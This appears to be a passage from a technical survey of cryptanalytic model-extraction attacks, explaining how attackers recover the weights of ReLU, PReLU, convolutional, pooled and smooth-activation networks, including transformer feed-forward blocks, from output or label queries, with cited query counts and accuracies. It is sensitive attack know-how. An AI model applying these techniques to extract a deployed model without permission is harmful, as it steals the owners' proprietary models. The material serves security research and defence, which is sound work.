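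To see how common the problem is, they trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They fed the networks random inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. For the most extreme neuron in each layer, the probability of being in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. A neuron that is active with probability p is active on exactly one of two random inputs with probability 2p(1 − p). In a search for a million dual points, each neuron's share of the points was roughly proportional to this probability. Random search therefore needs exponentially more queries to find the most extreme neurons as depth grows.

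Giving up on one persistent neuron spoils the next layer. Treating its weights as zero gives the attacker a wrong Γ, and every signature they compute from it is tilted. For layers of width d with random weights and half the neurons active, Ito and colleagues show that the angle θ between the true and the recovered signature satisfies

sin θ ≤ √(2/d),

however many dual points the attacker collects. For d = 256, the limit is about 5 degrees. This is only an upper bound, so the proof leaves open that the real error is smaller. The experiment settles that question. When they left out one persistent neuron in layer 15, the errors in layer 16 remained substantial even with 40 dual points per neuron. With layer 15 complete, three points were enough to make the error almost vanish.

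Their solution, CrossLayer Extraction, uses the fact that a neuron that never switches acts as a plain linear function. Suppose a persistent neuron has pre-activation 2h₁ + h₂ + 5, where h₁ and h₂ are outputs of the layer before and so never negative. Let m be the output of an ordinary neuron in the same layer, and let a neuron in the next layer have pre-activation

3m − 2(2h₁ + h₂ + 5) + 4 = 3m − 4h₁ − 2h₂ − 6.

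The next neuron's boundary is flat in m, h₁ and h₂, which the attacker can calculate. The attacker recovers the boundary's normal, (3, −4, −2), from its dual points. The last two entries are a multiple of the persistent neuron's weights, (2, 1). The copy includes the persistent neuron without a ReLU, so the neuron's sign doesn't matter and its bias becomes part of the next layer's bias.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only mixtures of their weights from the next layer's neurons. These mixtures are enough to build a working copy, but the attacker can't separate them into the original neurons. In one test with four missing neurons in a layer of 128, the mixtures varied in two independent directions, so two of the four were persistent and the other two were dead.

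Matching also gets harder. Because m depends on h₁ and h₂, pairs of dual points often agree by chance. In the 128-wide network, the test rejected only 12% of false pairs, but 95.5% of false triples and all false groups of four. Checking groups of four among n points can take on the order of n⁴ comparisons, which is polynomial but grows quickly with n.

The copy is wrong whenever a neuron that the attacker treated as persistent or dead switches. If there are k such neurons, and each is in its rarer state on a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is wrong on at most a fraction kε of inputs. CrossLayer Extraction avoids the exponential search by accepting errors on a small fraction of inputs, whereas the 2024 attack aimed to recover the complete function.

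The evidence for exponential growth comes from trained networks and random inputs, so it applies to one way of searching and doesn't establish a lower bound for every attack. It also concerns networks much deeper than the one with four hidden layers that Carlini and colleagues tested. They noted that their attack can't recover a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, but they considered such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks. The experiments by Ito and colleagues make that view hard to defend for deep networks.

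Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism but still use the word "polynomial". Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, call the 2024 attack polynomial in theory and cite the cross-layer method as the way to handle always-active neurons. In 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo called both their own attack and the one by Carlini and colleagues entirely theoretical, because neither allowed for rounding errors. Their later paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, showed that a complete attack from labels is possible on small networks, recovering ones with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

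### Grouping the bends faster

Carlini and colleagues' timings exclude the step of deciding which dual points come from the same neuron. Their test collects the directions along both bends, about 2d vectors for a layer with d inputs, and computes how many are linearly independent. Chen and colleagues get the same answer from four normals, two at each bend. If both bends come from the same neuron, its weight vector lies in the plane spanned by each pair of normals, so the four normals can't all be independent. The test needs at least four previous-layer neurons that are active at both points.

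A second test is faster still. At each dual point, take the unit normals n₁ and n₂ on the two sides and compute

v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

This removes the part of n₁ that points along n₂. The remainder, v, is close to the neuron's weight direction if the weights are nearly perpendicular to n₂, as random vectors in many dimensions are. For random unit weights, the expected cosine distance between v and the true direction is at most 1/d. The attacker compares two dual points with a single inner product of their v's. Labels don't show on which side the neuron is active, so the attacker computes v with n₁ and n₂ in both orders and keeps the best match.

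On 2,000 dual points from the CIFAR-10 network, this took about a minute. Chen and colleagues estimate that the original test would take 847 hours. The next table gives their times for recovering signatures. Most of the times for the original test are extrapolated from small samples.

| Network and layer | Access | New tests | Original test | Signatures found by new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10, layer 1 | labels only | 0.05 h | 0.92 h | 64 of 64 |
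| 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10, layer 2 | labels only | 4.2 h | about 1,480 h | 64 of 64 |
| 64-64⁽⁴⁾-10, layer 3 | labels only | 6.6 h | about 1,080 h | 26 of 64 |
| 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10, layer 1 | labels and gradients | 6.4 h | about 826,000 h | 256 of 256 |
| 3072-256⁽³⁾-64-10, layer 2 | labels and gradients | 4.2 h | about 93,600 h | 238 of 256 |

The estimate for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network is 94 years for only 100,000 dual points. If that is even roughly right, Carlini and colleagues were very optimistic to expect a million points to take "weeks", at least for that layer.

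Queries are now the larger burden. The second layer of the 64-wide network took about 1.8 billion queries. The third took about 4.9 billion, and fewer than half of its signatures were recovered. Like the wiggle, the v test becomes unreliable in narrow layers, so Chen and colleagues used the four-normal test for layers 2 and 3 of that network. They also apply the v test to convolutional networks.

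Faster grouping doesn't determine any signs. To find them, Canales-Martínez adapted the linear-system method to labels in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A linear system can work because the normal of the decision boundary is a weighted sum of the directions in which the target layer's neurons respond to the input, and an inactive neuron has weight zero whatever the normal's length. The system again needs as many degrees of freedom as the layer has neurons, which deep layers rarely provide. That would fit the words "Some Layers" in the title of a 2025 paper by Canales-Martínez and Santos, *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*.

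### Filling the gaps by training on labels

An attacker who has recovered only part of a network can train the rest on the original's answers, which is known as distillation. Biswas and colleagues combine distillation with geometric recovery. They first recover as many weight directions as they can, then try many combinations of signs and keep those that best reproduce the original's labels on a stored set of inputs. Next, they estimate biases from the dual points, fit an output layer, and train the rest of the copy on labels while holding the recovered weights fixed.

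Across 40 runs on the two smallest synthetic networks, the copies agreed with the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 unseen inputs. On two networks trained on CIFAR-10, agreement was 56.4% and 58.3%. That is low for a copy, but these copies did better than distillation alone on all three measures used. The geometric stage had the privileged access described above, so an attacker with only labels would start from fewer and less accurate directions.

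When Biswas and colleagues ran the sign test without access to the true weights, it got more signs wrong. The finished copies still agreed closely with the original because training had compensated for the wrong signs, though it had not corrected them.

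## What changes with leaky ReLUs, convolutions and pooling?

The kink methods do not need ReLUs as such. They need an activation made of straight pieces with a finite number of corners, so that the network is still affine between boundaries. If the activation's slope jumps from m₋ to m₊ at a corner, the second difference at a critical point is

a·h·|w·d|·(m₊ − m₋).

For a ReLU, the last factor is 1. For other activations it may be unknown, but it is the same in every direction d, so it cancels when the attacker takes ratios.

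HardTanh cuts off values below −1 and above 1, so it has two corners, and each first-layer neuron has two parallel boundaries, w·x + b = −1 and w·x + b = 1. These lie 2/|w| apart, so the attacker can work out the length of w as well as its direction. The attacker also doesn't need to determine the sign of w and b, because HardTanh(−z) = −HardTanh(z), and changing the sign of the outgoing weight makes up for a wrong guess. Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026) cover HardTanh, leaky ReLU and several other activations in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, including a step function, whose output jumps instead of bending. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) attack smooth activations such as GELU, which have no corners, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*.

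### A slope on the negative side

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a fixed number s, often a small one such as 0.01. A PReLU (parametric ReLU) has the same shape, but training sets a separate s for each neuron. Both satisfy

σ(z) = s·z + (1 − s)·ReLU(z).

The first term is linear and drops out of the second difference, which leaves (1 − s)·a·h·|w·d|. At s = 0.01 the kink is almost as large as a ReLU's. At s = 0.9 it is a tenth as large as a ReLU's, so the same rounding error causes ten times the relative error.

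Unlike a ReLU, the neuron now passes information on both sides of its boundary. In the earlier two-layer example, a second-layer neuron had the pre-activation 3A − B − 4, where A and B were the outputs of the first-layer neurons. Suppose B's activation has slope ½ on the negative side. At (−1, 2), A outputs 1, while B has pre-activation −2 and outputs −1. The second-layer neuron is at a critical point, because 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. Moving along x₁ changes A and B's outputs by 1 and ½, and moving along x₂ changes them by 2 and −½. Up to a common factor, the measurements give

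w_A + ½w_B = 2.5 and 2w_A − ½w_B = 6.5.

The solution is w_A = 3 and w_B = −1. With ReLUs, B would be inactive at this point, so w_B would be missing from the signature. A single critical point in a leaky ReLU network therefore gives a complete signature if the attacker knows the earlier slopes and controls enough directions.

Biswas and colleagues prove this in general. Multiplying a layer's pre-activations by slopes of s and 1 never reduces the number of independent directions, whereas a ReLU's zeros can. But a narrow layer still limits that number in every later layer, and small slopes make the equations sensitive to numerical error. With s = 0.01, a change that passes through three neurons with negative pre-activations shrinks to a millionth of its size.

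Biswas and colleagues point out that some neurons that never switch in a ReLU network do switch in a leaky one, because a leaky ReLU has a non-zero slope s for negative inputs. For example, ReLU(x) + 1 is never zero, but the leaky version is zero at x = −1/s. The slope also means that a weight between two neurons that are never positive together can affect the output.

These differences might explain why Biswas and colleagues did much better on the deepest layer of their leaky network than on the ReLU version. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because for leaky ReLUs they relaxed the numerical test for accepting a signature and kept candidates that agreed with the true weights, which a real attacker wouldn't know. The advantage also varied between architectures and layers.

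### Finding the slope and the sign together

For a ReLU, the neuron sign says which side the activation blocks. A PReLU blocks neither, and for any positive s,

σₛ(z) = −σ₁⸝ₛ(−s·z),

where the subscript is the slope on the negative side. A neuron with slope ½ therefore computes the same function as one with slope 2, reversed and rescaled incoming weights, and a reversed outgoing weight. If any positive slope is allowed, the attacker can pick either sign and adjust the slope to match. If all slopes are known to be below 1, the sign is fixed, and the positive side is the steeper one.

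*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that each neuron's slope s on the negative side is between 0 and 1. The older sign tests work badly with such slopes. The one-neuron test relies on the output staying constant on one side, but now it changes on both. The wiggle test compares the sizes of the changes on the two sides, but the target neuron now contributes to both. If it changes by Δ on the positive side, it changes by sΔ on the negative side, so the difference in squared length falls from Δ² to (1 − s²)Δ², which is only 19% of the original signal at s = 0.9.

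In a 250-200-200-1 network with slopes between 0.9 and 1, the wiggle method got 49 of 200 signs wrong in the first layer and 52 of 200 in the second. In a 196-50-50-1 network with slopes between 0 and 1, it got 2 of 50 wrong in the first layer and 15 of 50 in the second.

One of the 2025 attack's two replacements compares the network's response to the neuron on the two sides of a critical point. If the output changes by 4 per unit of pre-activation on one side and by 1 on the other, the first side is positive and the slope s is ¼. The method requires control over every neuron in the layer, and the attacker cannot refine the estimated slope afterwards.

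The other method, called neuron splitting, leaves the slope s unknown until the next layer. The attacker replaces each neuron with a pair that computes max(z, 0) and min(z, 0). If the original neuron has outgoing weight w, the pair has outgoing weights w and s·w. Only one neuron in the pair is non-zero at a time, so each critical point in the next layer reveals one weight per pair. The attacker merges several points to get both, as with partial signatures.

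In the example above, suppose an attacker doesn't know B's slope s. The attacker measures (3, −1) at (2, 1), where B is positive, and (3, −½) at (−1, 2), where B is negative. The ratio of the second entries gives s = ½, and the entry with the larger magnitude marks the positive side. Refining the next layer's weights also refines the slopes. In tests on eight networks, splitting found every sign.

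The complete attack was also far more accurate with splitting, and used fewer queries, on these networks trained on random data:

| Network | Two-sided comparison: queries | Worst-case error | Neuron splitting: queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-10-1 | 299,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 47,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-16-16-1 | 682,000 | 0.55 | 86,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-32-32-1 | 2.7 million | 0.03 | 409,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

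The attack also worked on networks that distinguish two MNIST digits. The largest, 784-60-1, took about 4.5 million queries and had a worst-case error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Networks with two hidden layers required shrinking the images to 14 × 14 pixels. With all 784 inputs, the refinement step often failed on some neurons, so the attack couldn't recover the deeper layers. The same failure occurred in large ReLU networks, so the PReLU is probably not the cause.

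Raw outputs are not essential. If a classifier returns probabilities q computed from raw scores y in the usual way, then

ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = yᵢ − yⱼ,

and the attacker can treat this difference as the output of a network with a slightly different last layer. The top two of ten probabilities were enough for a 32-16-10 and a 784-10-10 network. A 20-10-10 network needed at least three, because some critical points could not be reached with two.

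With PReLUs, the attack fails on expansive networks, where the previous layer is wider than the one before it. A ReLU sets about half of the previous layer's outputs to zero, so about half of the weights drop out of each system of equations, but with PReLUs every weight stays in. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) overcome this limit in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, using only class labels. They found that the values inside an expansive PReLU network obey linear constraints, and worked out how many. For example, twenty pre-activations computed from ten inputs can vary in at most ten directions, so at least ten linear equations always hold among them. Their recovery method takes these constraints into account. They also allow slopes above 1, using a symmetry they call flip-and-scaling, and tested the attack on several hundred expansive networks.

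### Convolutions are constrained matrices

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. At each position, a neuron takes the weighted sum of the patch under the kernel and adds a bias. For a kernel (c₁, c₂, c₃) and a row of four inputs, the layer has two neurons, with incoming weights

(c₁, c₂, c₃, 0) and (0, c₁, c₂, c₃).

A convolution is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks without modification.

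A convolutional layer reuses the same weights across the image, so an attacker who recovers each neuron's weights separately does a lot of unnecessary work. The first layer of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier from 1998, has 1,024 inputs and 4,704 neurons. Its full matrix has 4.8 million entries but only 150 distinct weights, in six 5 × 5 kernels. Rolnick and Körding noted that their algorithm ignores this repetition, so it does more work on larger images.

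With weight sharing, a critical point of any neuron gives information about the whole kernel. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, merge partial signatures from different neurons. They first work out where each neuron's patch lies, which is difficult when entries are missing. They compare the measured vector with every possible position and keep the one with no zeros inside the patch and no non-zero entries outside it. This step also filters out most critical points from other layers, since they usually fit no position. Neurons that share a kernel also have the same sign, so there are only 22 signs to find for the 6,304 neurons in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers.

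### Kinks that max pooling hides and adds

Convolutional networks often follow each convolution with pooling, which replaces a small window of outputs, typically 2 × 2, with one number. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no kinks. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, which is why Rolnick and Körding excluded pooling from their method.

Max pooling hides many ReLU kinks. If one neuron in a window has pre-activation 0 and another has 2, pooling selects the 2, and a small change in the first neuron has no effect. The kink can show only if all the other pre-activations in the window are negative. In a window of four, if each of the other three were negative half the time, independently, only one kink in eight would meet this condition.

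Pooling also adds kinks where no neuron's pre-activation is zero. When two positive values tie for the largest, a small step changes which one is selected. Since

max(z₁, z₂) = z₂ + ReLU(z₁ − z₂),

the tie behaves like the critical point of an extra neuron whose weights are the difference between the two real neurons' weights. An attacker who mistook it for an ordinary critical point would record a neuron that doesn't exist.

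Chen and colleagues use these ties to find the kernel. Take a kernel (c₁, c₂) = (2, 1) with bias −1 on three inputs, so that the pre-activations are 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 2x₂ + x₃ − 1. At (2, 1, 3) both equal 4. The two patches are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and because the bias is shared, it cancels:

c₁·(2 − 1) + c₂·(1 − 3) = 0.

This gives c₁ = 2c₂, the correct ratio. The attacker can tell which two patches tied from the non-zero entries of the measured vector. Recovering a 5 × 5 kernel with one input channel takes 24 independent equations of this kind. In deeper layers, the attacker calculates the patches from the layers already recovered.

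The attacker cannot find the bias from ties alone, so they also need one visible ReLU kink. At (0, 1, −4), the first pre-activation is 0 and the second is −3, so the kink is visible. Solving 2·0 + 1·1 + b = 0 gives b = −1. The same point also determines the sign, because with the wrong sign the second pre-activation would be +3 and pooling would have hidden the kink.

Visible ReLU kinks become rare in deeper layers, while ties are much more common. If random search finds no ReLU kink, the attacker can use the recovered kernel to look for one. The table shows results for a modernised LeNet-5 and two other networks. The attackers knew the architecture in every case.

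| Network | Each query returns | Recovered | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | full output | both convolutional layers | 339,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| LeNet-5 | full output | both convolutional layers | 164 million | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LeNet-5 with one fully connected hidden layer of 20 | full output | everything | 211 million | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LeNet-5 | label | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

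The fully recovered network has about 10,800 weights and biases. On the standard LeNet-5, Chen and colleagues also recovered the weights of 112 of the 120 neurons (93.33%) in the first fully connected layer. They say they missed the other eight because those neurons almost never switch.

The label-only result comes from the same group's hard-label paper. Chen and colleagues group the bends in the decision boundary by kernel instead of by neuron, so two bends can be evidence for the same kernel even if they come from different parts of the image. The attack took 12.65 hours for both layers. An earlier label-only attack by Sun and colleagues, on a LeNet-5 with average pooling, took 191 hours for the second layer alone, although the two papers may have used different hardware.

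### Skip connections

In a residual network (ResNet), skip connections carry a layer's output past one or more later layers. A neuron's boundary still bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, but the size of the bend no longer gives a single weight. For example, a neuron may receive an earlier neuron's output both directly, with weight w, and through an intermediate neuron, with weights u and then v. While the intermediate neuron is active, the size of the bend gives w + uv.

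Rolnick and Körding outlined a way to work backwards but did not test it. For each neuron, the attacker first finds the weights from the layer immediately before it, then uses them to subtract the indirect paths and find the weights from the layer before that. An attacker with physical access has another way to separate the layers. Qaiss and colleagues describe an attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic measurements to learn the state of individual ReLUs in networks that are not fully connected.

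### Working out an unknown convolutional architecture

For a fully connected network, the unknown architecture is just a list of layer widths. A convolutional network has many more settings. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that recovered the eight-layer networks) infer them from the vectors that the attacker measures at critical points anyway:

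- **Layer type.** A fully connected neuron's vector has non-zero entries everywhere. A convolutional neuron's vector covers one patch, and a pooling tie covers two.
- **Kernel size and stride.** The patch has the size of the kernel, and the distance between neighbouring patches is the stride, the step by which the kernel moves.
- **Padding and channels.** If the network pads the image with zeros, patches at the edge contain only part of the kernel. Vectors that use the same kernel are multiples of one another after shifting, so the number of distinct kernels gives the number of output channels.
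- **Pooling.** The pairs of patches that tie show which neurons share a max-pooling window, and from this the attacker gets the window's size and stride. The method also recognises average pooling and no pooling.

The vectors have the same form whether the attacker measures them from raw outputs or labels, so the inference works in both settings. The attacker determines each layer's architecture before recovering its weights.

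Liu and colleagues tested this on the networks used in earlier convolutional attacks and on one they designed to combine varied settings. They recovered all of these architectures exactly, with few extra queries and slightly more running time. But the method can only select from a fixed set of options, and it assumes a plain sequence of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, so it does not cover skip connections.

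## What works when the activation is smooth?

A network with a smooth activation has no kinks, so the attacker needs another way to tell its neurons apart. Take one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ cₖ·s(wₖ·x + bₖ) + constant,

where s is the activation and neuron k has incoming weights wₖ, bias bₖ and outgoing weight cₖ. The second derivatives of f form a matrix called the Hessian:

H(x) = Σ cₖ·s″(wₖ·x + bₖ)·wₖwₖᵀ.

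The matrix wₖwₖᵀ has the product of the neuron's i-th and j-th weights in row i, column j. It has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of wₖ. For a ReLU, s″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the attacker can observe the neurons one at a time. With a smooth activation such as tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, nearly every neuron contributes at nearly every input, and the attacker can measure only the sum of their contributions.

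The signal is also weaker. At a kink, the second difference is proportional to the step h, but for a smooth function it is proportional to h². With h = 0.001, the smooth signal is about a thousand times smaller for comparable weights, so rounding errors affect it more. Larger steps help only until higher derivatives start to distort the measurement.

The attacker can still separate the neurons by measuring the Hessian at several inputs, because the matrices wₖwₖᵀ stay the same and only their coefficients change. Suppose a network has two neurons, and the attacker measures H₁ at one input and H₂ at another:

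| Matrix | First row | Second row | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 3, 3 | 3, 9 | 18 |
| H₂ | 2, 1 | 1, 5 | 9 |
| H₁ − H₂ | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 0 |
| H₁ − 2H₂ | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |

A non-zero 2 × 2 matrix has rank one exactly when its determinant is zero. The determinant of H₁ − tH₂ is 9(t − 1)(t − 2), so apart from multiples, only the combinations in the last two rows, t = 1 and t = 2, have rank one. The rows of these two matrices give the directions of the weight vectors, (1, 2) and (1, −1). One Hessian would not be enough, because a symmetric matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways.

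### When the function does and doesn't fix the weights

This separation fails if the Hessian is the same everywhere, as it is for the quadratic activation s(z) = z². Without biases, two such neurons might compute

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂².

The left side is a network with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and outgoing weights of 1. The right side is a network with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 2. They compute the same function, so an attacker cannot tell them apart with any number of queries, and weight recovery is impossible. Functionally equivalent extraction is still easy, because the function computed by a quadratic network with d inputs has only d(d + 1)/2 coefficients to measure.

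For tanh, the function does determine the weights. Fefferman (1994) proved this in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* by letting the input move along a line and allowing its position t to be a complex number. On real inputs tanh stays between −1 and 1, but at the imaginary numbers ±iπ/2, ±3iπ/2 and so on it goes to infinity. These points are called poles. A neuron tanh(2t − 2) has its poles at

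t = 1 ± iπ/4, 1 ± 3iπ/4, and so on.

The poles all have real part 1, which is the neuron's critical point. Adjacent poles are π/2 apart, and dividing π by this spacing gives the size of the weight, 2. The poles therefore give the same information as kinks in a ReLU network, along with the length of the weight vector, which can't be determined from a kink.

Poles also show which layer a neuron is in. Near a first-layer pole, the first-layer output takes every sufficiently large complex value, so the pre-activation of a second-layer neuron hits a pole of tanh infinitely often. Second-layer poles therefore accumulate around each first-layer pole. Third-layer poles accumulate around those, and counting the levels gives the depth. The theorem excludes special cases, such as zero weights or two biases of equal absolute value in one layer. The order of the neurons and their signs remain ambiguous,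 the signs because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

An attacker can't use this directly. They can query only real inputs, and extending a function from real to complex inputs can magnify even a tiny measurement error without limit.

### Searching for rank-one matrices

The two-neuron calculation extends to larger networks. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (2018) applies it to networks whose weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can be no more neurons than inputs. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, removed that limit. Their networks have one hidden layer, incoming weight vectors of length 1 and outgoing weights of 1. The attacker knows the number of neurons, m, and proceeds as follows:

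1. They estimate the Hessian at many random inputs from differences between outputs.
2. They write each Hessian as a long list of numbers and find the m-dimensional space that fits these lists best. With enough inputs, this is the space of all combinations of the m matrices wₖwₖᵀ.
3. They start from a random unit vector u and repeatedly adjust it to bring uuᵀ closer to that space. If the search succeeds, u ends up at some wₖ or −wₖ.
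4. They restart until they have found all m neurons. If every neuron is equally likely to turn up, this takes on the order of m log m runs.
5. They measure second and third derivatives at the origin along each recovered direction. Solving two linear systems then gives s″(bₖ) and, up to the neuron's sign, s‴(bₖ). The third derivative settles the sign, and the second gives an estimate of the bias.
6. They refine the biases by training a copy with the recovered weights held fixed.

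Unlike kink methods, this method fails when the network has too many neurons for its number of inputs. With D inputs, symmetric matrices have D(D + 1)/2 independent entries. Once there are about D²/2 neurons, their matrices can combine to give any symmetric matrix, so every direction u fits perfectly and the search can't pick out the correct ones. With two inputs, this happens at three neurons.

Fornasier and colleagues prove that below this ceiling the method works with high probability, using on the order of D·m²·log² m queries. The proof covers large networks with random weights in which m·log² m is at most a constant times D². It requires noise-free outputs and an s″ that keeps rising or keeps falling across the range of the biases. This limits the biases to about ±0.6 for tanh and ±1.5 for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and it rules out the quadratic activation, whose s″ is constant. The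 proof also assumes that the Hessians vary enough to reveal every neuron, and they leave proving this as an open problem. When there are more neurons than inputs, the search may stop at false solutions, and the theory doesn't cover how long it takes to get past them.

This was not a problem in their tests on tanh networks, all of which had random weights. The largest had 50 inputs and 1,000 neurons, close to the ceiling of 1,275. The method recovered all its weights and biases in each of ten runs, in under five minutes. It used about 3,900 Hessians, or roughly 20 million queries at 2D² + 1 queries per Hessian. Training another network of the same size for 50 minutes did not recover the original at any of the learning rates they tried.

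### Deeper networks and transformer blocks

With a second hidden layer, the rank-one matrices no longer stay fixed. If a second-layer neuron has pre-activation z(x), the second derivative of its output is

s″(z)·∇z∇zᵀ + s′(z)·∇²z,

where ∇z is the gradient of z and ∇²z its Hessian. The second term is a combination of first-layer matrices wₖwₖᵀ, as before. The first term is a new rank-one matrix, and its direction ∇z combines the neuron's own weights with those of the first layer. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) calls such directions entangled weights. They depend on the slope of each first-layer neuron, so they change from input to input. If the attacker keeps the inputs close together, the directions hardly move and the same kind of search can find them. The attacker must then work out which directions belong to which layer, and fit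 the remaining quantities by gradient descent.

*Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (2021) extends this to more layers and tests it on networks with random weights. Random weights help because every weight affects the output and the weight vectors are far from parallel. Trained networks may not have either property. Fornasier and colleagues describe the results for deep networks as partial and leave a complete method, including biases, for future work.

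Trained weights do appear in recent tests on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer contains many small networks with one hidden layer each, called feed-forward blocks, which commonly use smooth activations. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked such blocks in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The blocks have 64 inputs, 128 neurons and 64 outputs, and use one of two activations:

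- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z;
- SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z).

In these tests, the attacker can choose the block's inputs and read its outputs directly, which is far more access than a user of the whole classifier has.

One set of 8,193 queries around a single input gives a Hessian for each of the 64 outputs. The same neurons appear in all of them with different coefficients, so the attacker can compute as many mixtures as they need without further queries. Counting equations and unknowns shows that they need at least five mixtures. With four, Hasan and Vassilev recovered no direction well. With 16, the average alignment between true and recovered directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is perfect.

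That is much less precise than recovery from kinks, since an alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. The directions were still useful. Hasan and Vassilev held them fixed, fitted the rest of the block with 12,000 more queries, and put the copy into the original classifier. The modified classifier's predictions matched the original's on 92.8% of images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. Recovery was poor with steps of 0.003 or less and became stable at 0.01, as expected from a signal proportional to h².

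Many language models use gated blocks instead, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them, the gate, through the activation. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, find candidates for the gate weights from Hessians, then compare the outputs at x and −x. If a unit's two sums are G and U, its output with SiLU is U·SiLU(G), and

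- half the sum of the outputs at x and −x is GU/2;
- half their difference is U·(G/2)·tanh(G/2).

Reversing the sign of the gate weights changes the sum but not the difference, so the attacker can use the difference to find the sizes of the weights and the sum to find their signs.

When blocks from six layers of a Qwen language model were run in high-precision arithmetic, the recovered copies had median relative output errors between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. In four tests with less precise arithmetic, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%. The attacker queried each block directly, as with the image classifiers. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the complete model's outputs is still unsolved.

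### Training a larger copy and clustering its neurons

An attacker can avoid measuring derivatives by training a copy, provided the copy's neurons end up matching the original's. Training a copy of the same size often gets stuck. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues trained 20 such copies of a network with four inputs and four hidden neurons, and none fitted it exactly. Wider copies reach a near-perfect fit much more often, but they have too many neurons.

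The extra neurons follow a pattern. In a copy that fits perfectly, every original neuron must appear at least once, up to its sign or scale. It may appear as several neurons with the same incoming weights, whose outgoing weights add up to the original one. The remaining neurons cancel one another or add up to a constant or linear function. For example, 2·tanh(x) might appear as

0.5·tanh(x) + 1.5·tanh(x) + tanh(3x) − tanh(3x).

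The weight 3 is arbitrary, and another copy would probably have a different one. Martinelli and colleagues therefore train several copies, typically with four times the estimated number of neurons, and group similar weight vectors across all of them. Vectors that recur in most copies belong to the original, and the rest are left over from training. They merge each recurring group into a single neuron and fine-tune the result. In a deeper network, they recover the first layer this way, compute its outputs, and train new copies of the remaining layers.

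In the first test, the method recovered 118 of 150 small networks, with errors at the limit of machine precision. The networks were designed to be difficult, with many parallel boundaries. Seven of the 118 recovered versions had up to four extra neurons, which are easy to recognise and remove. The method failed more often on networks with many neurons per input.

For networks trained on images, the queries were simply the training images. The table shows some of the results for one hidden layer.

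| Data | Activation | True neurons | Recovered neurons, relative to true | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | sigmoid | 256 | 1.08 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MNIST | GELU | 64 | 1.08 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | sigmoid | 64 | 1.06 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 1.4 × 10⁻² |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |

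Smooth activations are no harder than ReLUs here. One example is softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a rounded version of the ReLU. The CIFAR-10 copy with ReLUs had almost twice as many neurons as the original, so the overhead of less than 10% that Martinelli and colleagues report in their abstract doesn't hold for every network. ReLUs also have the most symmetries of the activations they consider, so a wider copy has more ways to represent the same function.

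The deepest trained network in these tests was a 784-30-30-30-10 MNIST network with a smooth activation, which the method recovered with four extra neurons in the last hidden layer. Martinelli and colleagues say that larger networks take too much computing time to fit closely enough. They also don't know in general which queries are informative. Images of clothing worked as queries for a network trained on digits, but ordinary images can be too few or too similar until the attacker adds noise to them, as with Beiser and colleagues' 512-neuron network.

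### Straight stretches on both sides of the bend

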